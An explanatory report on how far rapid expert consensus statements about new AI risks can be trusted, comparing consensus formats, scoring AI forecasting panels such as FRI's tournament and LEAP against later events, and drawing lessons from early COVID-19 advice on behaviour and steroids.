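# How reliable is rapid expert consensus on new AI risks?

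## What a rapid expert consensus is, and what makes one reliable

A rapid consensus statement is joint guidance that a group of experts produces and endorses within days or weeks of an event. Medical experts have long used slower versions to write treatment guidelines where trials are scarce. In AI, the usual trigger is a laboratory's announcement that its model can do something no earlier model could. Outsiders cannot yet test the claim, but people with budgets and legal duties want to know within days how to respond.

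The first days of December 2026 are a fair example of rapid expert advice. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that by late November there were rumours that AI had broken some widely used encryption, though no public evidence confirmed a practical break. On 2 December the US National Security Agency told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to withstand a future quantum computer. Eight technology companies endorsed the government's guidance the same day. The security specialist Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government would not say which algorithms had the problem and that the specialists who could have explained kept quiet. By 3 December other experts were telling firms in the press to speed up their upgrades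 and not to panic, according to The Straits Times' *'Don't panic'* (2026). The two laboratories behind the findings did not describe them until 5 December, after most of the advice had been given. Anthropic (2026), jointly with OpenAI, wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the newer US standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. By then, a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*.

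Professional bodies, campaign groups, governments and companies commission this kind of guidance. Occasionally experts start the work themselves, as 21 cryptographers did in November when they formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group. A small group tends to write the text, and a larger group comments on it or signs it. Security chiefs, company boards, regulators and ministers use the guidance, but few of them can check the technical claims on their own.

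### Four kinds of product

News reports tend to use "experts agree" for four quite different kinds of consensus. The biggest difference between them is what a member had to do before the organisers counted that member as agreeing.

The simplest is the signed statement. A few people draft a text and others add their names. This can take a day, as with the eight companies, or longer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, spent weeks privately approaching hundreds of researchers before it published its March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. The letter then gathered more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the early signers to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost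 none had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer had not read the whole letter. The sample is small and self-selected, so nobody can say how many of the 50,000 felt the same way. But it shows that a signature may mean little more than "somebody should raise the alarm". A list of names also leaves out everyone who read the draft and declined, so it doesn't show what share of its readers agreed.

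In a jointly edited briefing, the members do some of the writing. One example is the April 2026 briefing on AI-found software flaws, which more than 60 contributors wrote and over 250 security chiefs reviewed in a single weekend, according to the training organisation SANS Institute (2026). Agreement in this format is mostly tacit. A contributor sees a draft, comments, and leaves his or her name on the result. Unless the editors also hold a vote on each recommendation, a reader cannot tell which advice everyone backed and which advice one editor liked. The new cryptographers' group, whose members serve in a personal capacity, may or may not work this way. Its first statement is still forthcoming, and it has not published a method. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024) sets out how groups should report the way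 they reached a consensus. Following this guidance lets outsiders see how a panel worked, but it does not establish whether the panel was right.

The Delphi method is more formal. Members answer a questionnaire anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Anonymity is meant to keep senior or loud members from dominating. The process is seldom quick. In *Nutcracker syndrome (a Delphi consensus)*, on a rare disorder of the veins, 20 specialists took from September 2023 to June 2024 to complete three rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 272 experts in late 2025 and came out the following June.

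A Delphi study reports consensus when the percentage of experts who agree passes a threshold, and each team picks its own threshold. Suppose 18 of 25 experts, or 72%, favour a recommendation. That would be consensus in *Development of the Italian Clinical Practice Guidelines on Bariatric and Metabolic Surgery*, which set the threshold at 66%. It would be "medium" consensus in *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), which uses steps of 60, 70 and 80%. It would fall short of even moderate consensus in *Prevention Strategies for All Hospital-Onset Urinary Tract Infections*, which used cut-offs of 76 and 88%. The Italian team also counted a 3 on its five-point scale as agreement, though many readers would take a 3 as neutral. Panels of the type that RAND, an American research organisation, developed to judge medical procedures avoid part of this problem.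 As *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes them, members rate a procedure from 1 to 9 and nobody has to agree. The organisers measure how closely the ratings cluster and can report that the panel disagreed.

The fourth form is the probability elicitation, or forecasting panel, in which each member gives a numerical forecast on a question that events will later settle. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs one on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with more than 330 domain experts (specialists in the subject) and 60 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts). In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and a co-author of FRI's work on LEAP, says he checks each definition in the question, works out whether the historical figures match the way the question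 will be resolved, looks for comparable trends, and then imagines he was wrong and asks why. Members do not have to converge, and they agree only to the extent that their numbers are close. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel took answers from 18 August to 15 September 2025 and published them on 10 November, twelve weeks after opening.

Signed statements and briefings can easily be produced within a week, but they record the least about who agrees with what. The Delphi method and forecasting don't have to take nine months, and much of the delay comes from recruitment, analysis and writing up. Still, someone who needs an answer within a week will generally get a signed statement or a briefing.

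### Agreement, repeatability, accuracy and calibration

Agreement is the share of panel members who hold a view. Repeatability is whether a second panel, chosen in the same way and given the same questions, would reach the same conclusion. Accuracy is how close a judgement comes to what turns out to be true. Calibration applies to probabilities and can only be judged over many of them. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about one time in five.

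Consensus studies mostly report the first of these. *A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat* counts it as a strength that agreement rose in each of three rounds, and cites endorsements from 184 organisations in 72 countries. Those figures suggest that the revisions made the text more acceptable to the panel, but they are not evidence that the recommendations would work. *Criteria required for an acceptable point-of-care test for UTI detection*, which used the Delphi method itself, acknowledges that Delphi results lack reproducibility because they "depend on the experts included within the panel". RAND's medical panels are the exception, since researchers have studied their reliability and validity at length.

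The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 20% to an event that happens scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the event does not happen, the score is 0.04. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

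A panel can move closer to agreement while its estimate becomes less accurate. In an invented example, ten security specialists estimate the chance that criminals will exploit a newly announced flaw within 30 days. Nine have read the same write-up, in which the vendor (the company that sells the affected product) describes the flaw as hard to exploit, and they answer 5%. The tenth has seen working attack code and answers 60%, so the average is 10.5%. After the organisers circulate the answers, the tenth member feels exposed and drops to 10%, which lowers the average to 5.5%. Criminals then exploit the flaw on day twelve. The squared error is 0.80 for the first average and 0.89 for the second, compared with 0.16 for the tenth member's original answer. A second panel that had read the same write-up would also have answered 5%, so the estimate would have looked highly repeatable too.

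In late summer 2025, FRI asked its LEAP panel for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of these seven famous mathematics problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by the time of the survey. Although the experts and superforecasters had different backgrounds, their median answers were almost the same, at 20.4% and 20.5%.

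About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the best known of the seven. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several automatic proof checkers the next day and that every step held.

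The forecast question is still formally open. Its resolution criterion, the written test that will decide it, depends on the Clay institute, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not intend to seek the prize money. If the question resolves as a yes by 2030, both medians will score about 0.63, and Mayland, who said 40%, will score 0.36. Mayland also gave only a 2% chance of a yes by 2027, because of the two-year rule, and that forecast will look very accurate even though the mathematics arrived in 2026.

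Although 335 people answered the question, it produced only one outcome, which is too little evidence to call the panel miscalibrated. A forecaster who is right to give events a 20% chance will still see one in five of them happen, and will get a Brier score of 0.64 each time. By ordinary statistical standards, it takes roughly 175 independent, resolved questions to tell whether events forecast at 70% really happen 70% of the time or only 60%, and nobody has that many for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Saeri and colleagues also note that their panel's probabilities summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The LEAP case does show that a planner who shelved the possibility until 2030 because the medians were nearly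 identical would have had about a year before it happened.

### What a statement can contain

Most rapid consensus statements mix four kinds of claim. Accuracy means something different for each kind, so each needs its own check.

| Kind of claim | Example, on encryption | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| About the present | The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards | Publication of the method, and outsiders who try to reproduce or extend it |
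| Forecast | Criminals will exploit the weaknesses before the end of 2027 | The outcome, if the question has a date and a resolution criterion |
| Recommendation | Move to post-quantum algorithms sooner than planned | Evidence that the move reduces harm, set against its cost and the alternatives |
| Value judgement | Secrecy about the details is worth the public confusion | No outcome can settle it; readers can ask whose values the panel holds and whether it stated them |

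Some phrases fit more than one row. "Not an immediate threat" could be a claim about what attackers can do today or a forecast about next month, and without a date nobody can judge whether it was right. Claims about the present should be the easiest to check, but in the encryption case the people who could have checked them lacked the details.

Recommendations cause the most trouble because they depend on all the other kinds. A security chief who accepts every technical claim in a statement may still reasonably reject its advice. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers with identical forecasts can reach different conclusions if they weigh the harms differently or face different constraints. They also note that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. They want panels to show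 whether experts disagree about facts, about models of how things work, or about values, which a consensus percentage alone doesn't show.

The Policy Delphi, a Delphi variant for questions with no single correct answer, keeps experts' forecasts separate from their values. Ojanen and colleagues ran one on European AI regulation in 2024, with 29 respondents over two rounds. For predictions such as the EU setting up citizen panels on AI, they asked separately how likely and how desirable the outcome was. The experts tended to think the policies they most wanted, including greater citizen participation, were less likely to happen. If the questionnaire had offered only "agree" or "disagree", a respondent who hoped for citizen panels would have given the same answer as one who expected them.

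## How well experts have predicted AI progress so far

Old forecasts are the best evidence on how far to trust an expert panel about AI, because we can compare them with what happened. Most of those that researchers have collected since 2021 are about benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems developers use to compare their models. Benchmark scores are easy to check, but rapid panels usually have to judge quite different questions, such as whether criminals can use a new model and how much damage they would do with it.

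The early record is poor. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted future scores on two benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, exam questions from dozens of subjects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI reached 50.3% on MATH, a score the forecasters had considered very unlikely, and that their predictions in a follow-up contest for 2023 were also too low. Machine learning researchers surveyed in mid-2022 did no better. They expected AI to need years before it could write a high school history essay, but ChatGPT could do so when it came out a few months later.

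Accounts of Steinhardt's contests disagree about who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* ranks AI experts below the forecasters. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters on the Hypermind platform were furthest off, and that Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. The contests are therefore a weak basis for ranking types of forecaster, though neither account describes any group as overestimating progress.

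### The 2022 tournament

The fullest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran in 2022 with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could talk each other round, and whether those who did best on near-term questions held any particular view of the long-term dangers. By mid-2025 events had settled 38 of the questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores. The participants had assigned these probabilities to four AI results that then occurred:

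| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Some events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% do happen, but rarely four out of four. The four misses are hardly independent, though. Language models improved much faster after 2022 than most participants expected, and that one misjudgment would have produced a miss on every line of the table.

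The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts. In both fields the domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on climate technology. Their lead on AI may therefore owe as much to general optimism about technology as to knowledge of the subject, though two fields are too few to tell.

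Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants outscored the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Expertise of some kind did help, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile.

However, individual participants did not beat two rules that need no expertise. One assumes that nothing will change, and the other, trend extrapolation, extends the recent trend into the future. FRI's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI questions, where scores rose steeply, so this finding applies to the full mix of topics, not to AI in particular.

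Taking the median forecast of 169 carefully chosen people improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat simply assuming nothing would change, but on these near-term questions it was not measurably better than extrapolating the existing trend.

FRI had also hoped that near-term scores would show whose long-term warnings to believe, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly changed either side's views. Neither side has a better record that a minister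 could use to choose between them. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### The monthly panel

FRI started LEAP in June 2025 and asks the panel's members new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote down their reasons, so it is possible to see why a forecast went wrong as well as by how much.

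In the late-summer 2025 survey, the median expert put the chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis came fourteen months after the survey closed. The proof is 17 million lines of code, according to Williams, and MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* now lists the hypothesis as solved.

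Because of the Clay institute's two-year wait, the median forecast of 10% by 2027 was too high for the question FRI wrote, though far too low for what most readers would think FRI was asking. Many of the members with low forecasts cited the two-year rule, but others gave numbers that make sense only if they ignored it. The medians therefore combine forecasts of mathematical progress with forecasts of the institute's process.

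Members' written reasons are easier to judge. According to LEAP's summary, members with low forecasts often argued that the problems needed deep new concepts that current language models could not supply, and several thought AI would first need an entirely new architecture, which proved unnecessary. Members with high forecasts often relied on a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company and its academic partners might solve one of the problems within a year or a year and a half. OpenAI, a competitor, solved one first, about twenty months after the remark. Hassabis had an obvious interest in sounding confident, but members who gave his remark some weight forecast better than those who dismissed it.

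The median also doesn't show how far apart the members were. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Murphy and colleagues find wide disagreement across the panel's other questions too. About half of the total variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

AI reached some later forecasts within weeks. In November and December 2025, LEAP asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, almost five years early. The gain in ability was smaller than the jump in the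 score suggests, because the section had only 15 problems at the time. A score of 33% means five correct answers, and earlier models had already solved three between them, according to a note below the post.

The panel has since raised its expectations slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the first one. Members predicted AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of all participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

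The same survey asked about AGI, defined as a system that outperforms a strong professional (90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they did, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047.

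Another question was about the time horizon measured by METR, an independent evaluator. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the record had risen by most of what the panel expected over eight months. For a rapid panel, the timing of such a result matters even more than the size of the error, because some members will have answered before it came out and others after.

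### Scoring superforecasters, researchers and companies together

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, compared forecasts with events up to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The comparison covers published forecasts from surveys, company leaders and a well-known scenario called *AI 2027*, as well as Todd's own. The table below shows some of the results, with the LEAP experts' median from Murphy and colleagues added to the first row.

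| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard maths problems with checkable answers | LEAP experts: 75% by 2030. Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
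| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who took a leader's "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Three of Todd's own formal forecasts fell within the stated range, and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

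Scoring forecasts before their deadlines favours this conclusion because underestimates can be identified first. A forecast of $90 billion by December can turn out too low in July, but nobody can show that it was too high until December is over. This bias cannot explain a FrontierMath score that passed the experts' 2030 figure in 2026, but it may exaggerate how one-sided the smaller errors are. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026, for example, may yet prove too high.

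The favourable mark for company leaders needs even more caution, because they did not answer the questionnaire. They made loosely worded public statements, so the result depends on which statements are counted. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk's view in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. They also cite a warning in May 2025 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. Either prediction would be a sizeable error if wrong, but vague claims are easy to count as nearly right. Todd is not a neutral judge either, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. However, many of the comparisons rest on public figures that readers can check.

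Todd and most of the other forecasters also correctly expected that AI would have no big effect on economic output or employment by now.

### Are the errors regular enough to correct for?

Forecasts of AI capabilities have fairly consistently been too low. This was true in 2021, 2022 and 2025, on mathematics, reading and programming, and among both experts and superforecasters. If panels always predicted that milestones would take twice as long as they did, readers could correct for this by halving the predicted time, but the size of the error varies.

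In a survey that asked people to forecast AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025, the median forecasts were generally close to the results. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a post by the research group Epoch AI, reports a forecast of 40% on FrontierMath and a result of 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 points too low. Doubling all of these forecasts would have made most of them less accurate.

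The same forecasters underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the forecasters' revenue predictions were too low by about a factor of two. It also compares the group's own scenario with what happened. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion some months later than predicted, and AI sped up AI research less than the scenario assumed.

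The size of the error may vary because small mistakes about the rate of progress compound over time. On FrontierMath, forecasters looking ahead to the end of 2025 were almost exactly right, while experts looking ahead to 2030 were badly wrong. Todd gives a related explanation for some personal misses, which is that early gains on a benchmark look tiny and are easy to extend in a straight line. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. A forecaster who adds two points a year will expect 10% three years later, and one who doubles the score each year will expect 32%. Todd argues that doubling is closer to how benchmark scores behave, at least until they approach 100%.

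The accuracy of trend extrapolation therefore depends on which trend is chosen. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate. Todd's forecasts often fell between the two, and progress continued at the faster rate. An organiser can still easily use trends as a baseline by drawing both trend lines before the panel meets and asking any member whose forecast falls below the slower one what will slow AI down. Given how the 2022 participants fared against simple extrapolation, anyone who departs from it should have to justify doing so.

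Any fixed correction will also go out of date, because forecasters learn. Todd had fixed both habits by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. In 2022 superforecasters were more sceptical about AI than experts, but by spring 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than experts did. They also expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030. Raising superforecasters' estimates by the gap that the tournament found would now correct the wrong group. Sarma and colleagues want frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running score for each type of forecaster, to show whether an old bias still holds. A forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015 showed that keeping such scores can identify people and methods that do much better than the rest.

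Until such scores exist, only a rough adjustment is defensible. A reader can treat a panel's date for a new AI capability as too late, and plan for the chance that the capability arrives well before then or already exists.

### Does the correction carry over to harm?

Rapid panels mostly face questions about harm, and FRI's 2025 study of AI and biological weapons shows how the answers can depend on forecasts of AI capabilities. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a median expert baseline of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had gained certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

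The study presented that assumption as hypothetical, and participants expected it to come true only in the future. But by 2025 the leading models already scored far above expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures this skill. By the experts' own reasoning, the figure that applied was probably closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

A little arithmetic shows how far a correction for this kind of mistake can go. If *p* is the probability that AI has the capability by 2028, the risk is roughly

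*p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × 0.3%.

An expert who puts *p* at 20% estimates the risk at 0.54%. If the capability already exists, *p* is 100% and the risk is 1.5%. Experts' record of underestimating benchmark progress is a good reason to raise *p*, but not to change the 1.5%, which is a separate judgement about how much a capable model would help somebody start an epidemic. If that number is five times too high, an expert who gets *p* right will still greatly overestimate the risk.

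In 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much access to language models helps novices with laboratory work, and the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and superforecasters predict the outcome. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology, the reverse of the pattern on AI benchmarks in 2022. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, which suggests that the models had helped less than they expected. Models can do very well on a written test about laboratory work without making a beginner much better at doing it.

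The forecasters also judged that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. In the earlier study, experts had predicted a fivefold rise in risk under a set of conditions that included a test score. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it is odd that the less direct evidence led to the larger estimate. A panel that sees a striking benchmark result the day after its release may well also infer a large rise in risk from it.

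Forecasts of rare harms are also much harder to check than forecasts of test scores. Whether the yearly risk of a catastrophic epidemic is 1.5% or 0.3%, there will most likely be none for decades. The low-probability events in the 2022 tournament did not occur, which gives no support to the idea that experts underestimate harm the way they underestimate progress on benchmarks. Harms such as fraud or break-ins to computer systems happen often enough for a panel to build a track record within a year or two.

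After the forecasters in the laboratory study saw the trial results and one another's answers, their estimates of the biological risk converged notably. The trial results were a sound reason to revise their estimates. But because the forecasters saw both, we can't tell from the narrower range alone how much of the convergence came from the trial results and how much from seeing one another's answers.

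## What speed costs: lessons from health emergencies

Few rapid statements about AI are old enough to check whether their advice was good. Medicine provides much better evidence on rapid advice. In early 2020, doctors and scientists had to advise governments and hospitals about a disease nobody had studied, and by 2023 researchers had enough trials and surveys to assess some of the most influential advice. The evidence mostly supported the broad advice on public behaviour. The advice on one important treatment was wrong for most of the patients in the trial that tested it, and many panels expressed more confidence than their evidence justified.

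### Advice on public behaviour

In April 2020, a team of 42 academics from eight countries, led by the psychologist Jay Van Bavel, published a review of what behavioural science could contribute during the pandemic. Other researchers cited it more than 3,000 times in two years, and governments drew on it for their strategies. Critics objected that some of the team had no experience of public health and that too much of the evidence came from rich Western countries.

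Ruggeri, Stock and colleagues (2023), in *A synthesis of evidence for policy from behavioural science during COVID-19*, checked 19 claims from the review against 747 articles that had appeared by June 2022. A team of 33 of the original authors and a team of 39 independent reviewers rated the evidence, and nobody could see anyone else's ratings. Both teams found evidence on 18 of the claims and judged that it supported 16 of them. Ten of the supported effects were small, five were medium and one was large. The other two claims were about persuasion, and the evidence showed no measurable difference from messages that stressed the benefit to the reader or the protection of other people. No claim pointed in the wrong direction. Nobody had tested the last claim, that "physical distancing" was a better term than "social distancing".

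That is a good result for a paper written in the first months of a pandemic, but the test was easy. Many of the claims said that something "can be effective" or "may be helpful", so a small effect in the right direction was enough to support them. The reviewers also accepted limited evidence. They counted the claim about fear and decision-making as supported, although no study had tested all of it. Only one paper directly tested whether support from both political parties makes people more willing to accept health measures. Of the 518 articles that the reviewers rated, more than 400 were laboratory or online studies, which often measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

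Imprecise wording also makes advice less useful. Van Bavel's group wrote that warning people about misinformation in advance can help protect them from it. After reading the evidence, Ruggeri and colleagues added that the protection lasts "for a limited time", which would have been useful to a minister planning a campaign in 2020.

The group probably did well because it drew on decades of research into how people behave, and the virus did not fundamentally change that behavior. Doctors who had to choose a treatment were in a worse position because all of their evidence came from other diseases.

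### The early advice on steroids

On 28 January 2020 the World Health Organization advised doctors not to give corticosteroids to patients with the new coronavirus unless they needed them for another reason, MedicalBrief reported. Corticosteroids are cheap drugs that reduce inflammation, and doctors had used them in earlier outbreaks. According to *Current evidence for directed and supportive investigational therapies against COVID-19*, the advice was based largely on experience with influenza and MERS, another coronavirus disease. Studies of SARS patients were either inconclusive or suggested harm. A review of influenza studies linked steroids to more deaths, but a later study that adjusted for differences between patients found no link. Doctors often give steroids to the sickest patients, which can make the drugs look more dangerous than they are.

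Other countries soon gave similar advice. Dagens, Sigfrid and colleagues (2020), in *Scope, quality, and inclusivity of clinical guidelines produced early in the covid-19 pandemic*, compared 18 guidelines, including the WHO's. Thirteen gave advice on steroids, all discouraging routine use, and nine of those gave no clear link to supporting evidence. Most countries had relied heavily on the WHO's text, so the agreement among the 13 guidelines largely reflected one opinion.

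The British RECOVERY trial then tested the question directly. According to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*, the trial's doctors randomly assigned 11,303 hospital patients to one of several treatments or to usual care between 19 March and 8 June 2020. Of these, 2,104 received the steroid dexamethasone and 4,321 received usual care alone. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group and 25.7% of the usual-care group had died, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

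Dexamethasone's effect depended on how ill the patients were. *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* reports that 29.3% of patients on mechanical ventilators died with the drug and 41.4% without it, or about 12 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Among patients who received oxygen but were not on a ventilator, the drug cut the death rate by about 18%. The RECOVERY Collaborative Group's paper, *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*, found no benefit for patients who needed no help with breathing. Of these patients, 17.8% died with the drug and 14.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance or to harm from the drug. They made up 24% of the trial, so the early advice was sound for about a quarter of hospital patients and wrong for the rest.

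The new evidence comes mainly from this one trial. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* notes that six other randomised trials found no difference in deaths, and that researchers stopped further steroid trials after RECOVERY reported its results. The WHO still recommended steroids for severely and critically ill patients in September 2020, seven months after advising against them.

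J. Kenneth Baillie, who led a February 2020 commentary in the *Lancet*, advised against steroids for this kind of lung injury but added that any doctor who used them should do so in a clinical trial, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Steroids could do more harm than good for coronavirus* (2020). Allowing for trials made the mistake in the early advice easier to find. Baillie later co-authored the RECOVERY paper. A flat ban would have protected the patients whom steroids might harm, but nobody would have learned that most hospital patients needed them.

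### Strong advice on weak evidence

A panel that lacks good evidence can still say so. Medical guideline panels usually grade the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A strong recommendation means that almost every well-informed patient would make the same choice, so a doctor can simply follow it. Strong advice on weak evidence is usually a mistake, but panels using GRADE, the most widely used grading system, can give it in five situations. In one, a treatment might work against a life-threatening illness. In another, a treatment has uncertain benefits and could do catastrophic harm, so the panel can strongly advise against it.

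In *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) checked how well American heart disease and cancer panels follow this principle across 2,528 recommendations. The panels label each recommendation as evidence-based or consensus-based, and mostly use consensus when evidence is scarce. The table shows only the recommendations backed by low-quality evidence, so that the two methods are compared on equally poor evidence.

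| Of recommendations on low-quality evidence | Consensus-based | Evidence-based |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease: strong | 58% of 200 | 38% of 304 |
| Heart disease: strong, and outside the five situations | 56% | 31% |
| Cancer: strong | 32% of 292 | 27% of 112 |
| Cancer: strong, and outside the five situations | 25% | 9% |

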